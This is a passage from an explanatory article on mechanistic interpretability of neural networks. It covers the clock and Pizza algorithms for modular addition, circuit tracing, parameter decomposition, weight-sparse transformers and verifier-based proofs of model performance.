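With 113 numbers on the circle, the second-best candidate would score 0.998, very close to the right answer's 1. The network therefore uses five circles, with w equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360°/113, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5. A candidate that is wrong by 8 gets 0.998 from the first circle but −0.99 from the second, and its total is only 1.4.

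Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm by looking for waves in the weights. The embedding is the table that turns each of the 113 numbers into a list of 128 values. They analyzed it with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 frequencies had a noticeable size, and the later parts of the network used five of them. The weights that lead from the neurons to the 113 possible answers contained the same five frequencies. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduced those weights with an error of less than 0.55%.

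They then calculated what the neurons contribute to each of the ten waves. For the cosine with frequency 14, it was mostly

44.6 · cos(wa) · cos(wb) − 43.6 · sin(wa) · sin(wb).

This is about 44 times the right-hand side of the first identity, which requires the two numbers to be equal.

The evidence so far shows that the pattern is present, but not that the network depends on it. To test whether it does, Nanda and colleagues changed the network and measured its loss, which was 0.00000024 before the changes.

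| Change | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that use one frequency each | 3% higher |
| Remove everything from the outputs except the five frequencies | 70% lower |
| Keep only the neurons' contributions to the ten waves | 50% lower |
| Remove those contributions and keep the rest | rises to 5.27 |

Without the ten waves, the network did worse than guessing at random among 113 answers, which gives a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. Removing any one of the five frequencies also seriously hurt the network's performance, while removing any other frequency did not hurt it. The network improved in the second and third rows, so the parts the explanation leaves out were slightly harmful.

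The explanation also accounted for a sudden jump in accuracy during training, which it wasn't designed to explain. The network first memorised its examples and failed on new ones, then suddenly got the new ones right after around 10,000 passes through the data, a pattern researchers call grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues saw that the algorithm had been growing gradually since about pass 1,400.

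This is one of the most complete explanations of a trained network, but it is still approximate. The sum of five scores accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs, and 79 neurons didn't fit a single frequency well. The researchers also had to think of trigonometry themselves. They say the analysis took a lot of manual effort and larger models will require automation.

### The same task with a different algorithm

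Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some use an algorithm the researchers call the Pizza instead of the clock algorithm. Both algorithms place the numbers on circles, so anyone who looked only at the embeddings would probably have concluded that all these networks used the clock algorithm.

The clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of a and b, which attention can do. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the point halfway between them, after which it needs only absolute values, and ReLU neurons compute those easily. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is at an angle of 15°, half of the 30° that stands for 1. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum. But the midpoint gets closer to the centre as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, and this weakens the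 score:

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

| Sum (modulo 12) | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which gives no information about the sum. The two algorithms should therefore behave differently when a network has only one circle. Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing the other circles. In a network without working attention, overall accuracy was 32.8%, and it dropped to zero for particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, because different circles fail on different pairs. In a network with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on the difference between a and b.

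With one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the first network's outputs. The clock formula still explained 75%, although it was the wrong algorithm. Someone who had tested only the clock formula might have concluded that it was partly right.

Small changes to a network's width or the strength of its attention can switch it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks use neither, and many run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a more abstract algorithm that these networks share.

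Weights can also look unreadable because researchers have analysed them with the wrong mathematics. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this happened with networks that multiply modulo a prime. Researchers looked for the waves that suit addition, so the networks seemed to use every frequency and to have a messier algorithm than the one for addition. But multiplication modulo a prime can be done by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁶, which equals 1 modulo 7, as does 8. If the numbers are arranged by exponent instead of by size, the network's weights contain only a few frequencies, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents.

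### Circuit tracing

A language model does far too many things for anyone to guess the right mathematics for each of them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore build a more readable stand-in for part of the model. They demonstrate the method on a language model with 18 layers, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. Train a "cross-layer transcoder" to imitate the model's MLP layers. It has many more features than the layers have neurons, but only a few are active at a time. The model with this substitute is the replacement model.
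2. Run the original model on one prompt. Fix the attention patterns and the rescaling of activations at the values they have there, and add a correction for whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. Label the features, drop the weak links and draw the rest as a graph.
5. Change some features and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

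According to *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the method, step 2 makes all the interactions between features linear, so researchers can add up separate contributions. The step also ties the graph to one prompt. Suppose a feature for France has an activation of 2, an attention head passes 70% of it on to a later word, and a feature for Paris receives it there with a weight of 0.5. The link is then 2 · 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.7. On another prompt, the head might pass on only 10%, and the same weights would give a link of 0.1.

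Multiplying only the weights between two features, without a prompt, would give a single graph for all inputs. But Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, point out that these "global weights" are so noisy that researchers need individual prompts to get clean graphs. Superposition is a likely cause. A feature for chess and one for Basque grammar may have a sizeable weight between them only because their directions overlap. The graph for a text about chess leaves this link out, because the Basque feature is inactive and the link contributes nothing, but a list of global weights includes it along with a huge number of other links that never matter.

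A graph also leaves much of the computation unexplained, even for its own prompt. It takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show what a head passed on but not why the head attended to that word. Gao and colleagues say later work has made some progress on this. The corrections from step 2 appear in the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. *circuit-tracer*, a public tool for this method, treats them as possible causes of every later feature, so an important part of the answer can come from an error node.

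The interventions in step 5 test the links better than they test the features' labels. People or other models still supply those labels, and a slightly wrong label can still lead to a correct prediction. The 36 + 59 example is unusually convincing because the labels were precise enough to predict which wrong year the model would write.

### Splitting the weights into parts

A replacement model is a different kind of network from the original, so it may learn structure that the original doesn't have. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid this by dividing up the original weights. Their approach, called parameter decomposition, treats all of a network's weights as one long list and writes the list as a sum of components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for each input.

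For the absolute-value network, a good decomposition is

(1, −1, 1, 1) = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, −1, 0, 1).

The first component is enough for positive inputs and the second for negative ones. Two copies of (½, −½, ½, ½) add up to the same weights, but neither copy is enough on its own, because each returns 0.75 for x = 3 instead of 3.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced an early version that trains the components with three losses. The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. For the minimality loss, they estimate which components matter most for an input, run the network with only those, and measure how much its output changes. The simplicity loss penalises components that have a high rank or extend over more layers than necessary. The method found the right components in three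 toy models whose mechanisms were known, including some components spread over several layers. But each component is as large as the whole network, so the method requires a great deal of computation.

A later version from 2025, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, made the components much smaller, and Bushnaq and colleagues build on it. They write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + Δ,

where each uv is a rank-one matrix, like the terms of the singular value decomposition, and Δ is whatever the others fail to cover. Unlike that decomposition, theirs can have more terms than the matrix has rows, which allows for superposition, and it chooses them for their effect on the network's output. A second network estimates how important each part is for each token, from 0 to 1. The complete loss is

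L = β₁L₁ + β₂L₂ + β₃L₃ + β₄L₄ + β₅L₅,

where the β's are fixed numbers that set how much each term counts.

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| L₁, adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when an algorithm searches for the most damaging way to switch off unimportant parts |
| L₂, stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when unimportant parts are switched off at random, fully or partly |
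| L₃, importance minimality | Using many parts for one token |
| L₄, frequency minimality | Parts that many tokens need, since these may combine several mechanisms |
| L₅, size of Δ | Weights that no part accounts for |

The first two terms require that one can switch off the unimportant parts in any combination, not just all together, without changing the output. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 5, so both are important. This requirement also prevents the method from creating a separate part for every training example, each of which produces the right output for that example only. Such a lookup table would reproduce the network's behaviour on those examples but reveal nothing about how the network works.

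Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, leaving out the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. The method used about 10,000 parts, of which an average token needed 205. When they varied the number of parts available by a factor of eight, the number in use hardly changed. Transcoders, by contrast, used more features whenever more were available, which suggests they were splitting real features into narrower ones.

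The 205 parts reproduce the model only roughly.

| What runs | Loss | Share of the original training compute that gives this loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| The important parts, with the others partly switched off at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only the important parts | 2.94 | 11.8% |

So the explanation captures about as much of the model's ability as the model had after an eighth of its training. The adversarial test, which searches for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant parts, exposed a more serious weakness. After 20 search steps, the predictions differed from the original ones by 0.83 (0 would mean no difference), but after 320 steps they differed by 40.2. Some of these combinations therefore matter a great deal. The researchers don't think perfect robustness is desirable, because an intensive search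 can exploit harmless noise, but they don't know how much robustness would be enough.

Many individual parts have a recognisable role. One responds to the word "it". Another helps the model attend to the previous few tokens, and removing it greatly reduced that attention. A language model wrote labels for the parts, but these sometimes left out the main pattern. For example, the labels for two parts didn't mention that they respond mainly to the tokens just after the start of a text. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one part by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with "o". This worked, but an adapter trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they had picked a favourable case.

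In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) extend the approach to models with up to 8 billion weights. They tie each part to a feature of the activations and train the parts to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers. To test whether the parts have coherent meanings, they give a language model four texts that activate the same part and one that doesn't, and ask it to find the odd one out, which it would do 20% of the time by guessing.

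| Model (one matrix from each) | Cao and colleagues' method | Bushnaq and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

Removing parts of Qwen-3-8B's weights also had 6.7 times as large an effect on the intended feature, relative to other features, as removing random parts. With the older method, this relative effect was no better than with random parts.

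These comparisons are less decisive than they look. Cao and colleagues ran the rival method themselves, and they decomposed only one matrix in each of the three models, which is well under 1% of Qwen-3-8B, though they decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small for a separate case study. They also dropped two of the older method's requirements, that the parts add up to the original weights and that unimportant parts can be switched off in any combination, because these had mixed or negative effects on their scores. Without these requirements, their method is closer to a transcoder, which they show is a special case of their framework. The parts are easier to label, but there is less reason to believe they are mechanisms of the original network.

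### Networks trained to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, to avoid having to take an ordinary network apart. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, which leaves only about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. Because each neuron then has so few connections, training is less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

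The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they froze everything else at its average activation. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Removing a circuit and keeping the rest of the model severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

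One circuit determines whether a piece of quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. It has only 12 nodes (neurons and other channels) and nine weights. One neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. The main components have only 41 connections in total, including those nine, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that one could find this circuit from the weights alone, without choosing a task first.

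Researchers used a circuit for closing lists to predict the model's mistakes. The model decides whether to write one closing bracket or two by averaging an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Suppose it writes two when the average is above 0.15. In 10 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets gives 0.2 and a flat list with one gives 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. But two opening brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should fail on long nested lists. The full model did fail on them, and extra brackets in a comment made it write two closing brackets where one was correct. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Predicting these mistakes is a much harder test than preserving accuracy on the original task, because the explanation had to be right about inputs that nobody had used to find it.

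*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models can have both simpler circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, so they are unlikely ever to compete with the best models.

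Most of each model also remains unexplained. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, taking about a day for each. The components of the list circuit have hundreds of other connections, and some nodes also have roles outside the task. Freezing a part at its average is also an imperfect test, and the researchers think full confidence would require a stricter one.

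To apply the idea to existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second example worked less well, and they call these results preliminary.

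### Scoring an explanation by what it proves

All the interventions described so far test a limited number of inputs and changes. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) instead use an explanation to prove how well a network performs on all its possible inputs. In the general procedure, described in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers turn the explanation into a program, called a verifier, that takes the network's weights and calculates an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach.

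They used small transformers that return the largest of several numbers. Suppose such a network reads four numbers between 0 and 63. Running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs would prove its exact accuracy without any explanation of how it works. But suppose someone proposes that it attends mainly to the largest number and copies it. A verifier could calculate how much more attention the larger number gets in each of the 4,096 possible pairs, then check how reliably the network copies each of the 64 numbers. If the attention and copying are good enough even in the worst case, this proves that the network is right on many inputs at once.

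A good explanation leads to a short proof and a guaranteed accuracy close to the true one. If the network attends to the first number instead of the largest, the same verifier can guarantee very little, but it won't guarantee anything false. The method is therefore appealing for checking explanations from any source, including a weight reader or the model itself. It would also account for the hidden neuron ReLU(x − 1000), since a proof about all inputs has to cover those above 1,000.

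So far, this kind of proof works only on very small networks. Gross and colleagues studied transformers with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, and even there they could shorten the part of the proof about copying only slightly. The main obstacle is the small errors an explanation leaves over. Suppose there are ten, each of which can shift the result by up to 0.1 in either direction. If they are independent, they mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.3. A proof has to assume they all shift the result in the same direction, for a total of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will nearly always be correct, but the proof fails. A language model would have vastly more of these errors.

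People still have to find the explanation and turn it into a proof, and the proofs did not lead to a new kind of insight into the networks. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead of the worst case. This might let the method work on larger networks, but it would weaken the guarantee for rare inputs.
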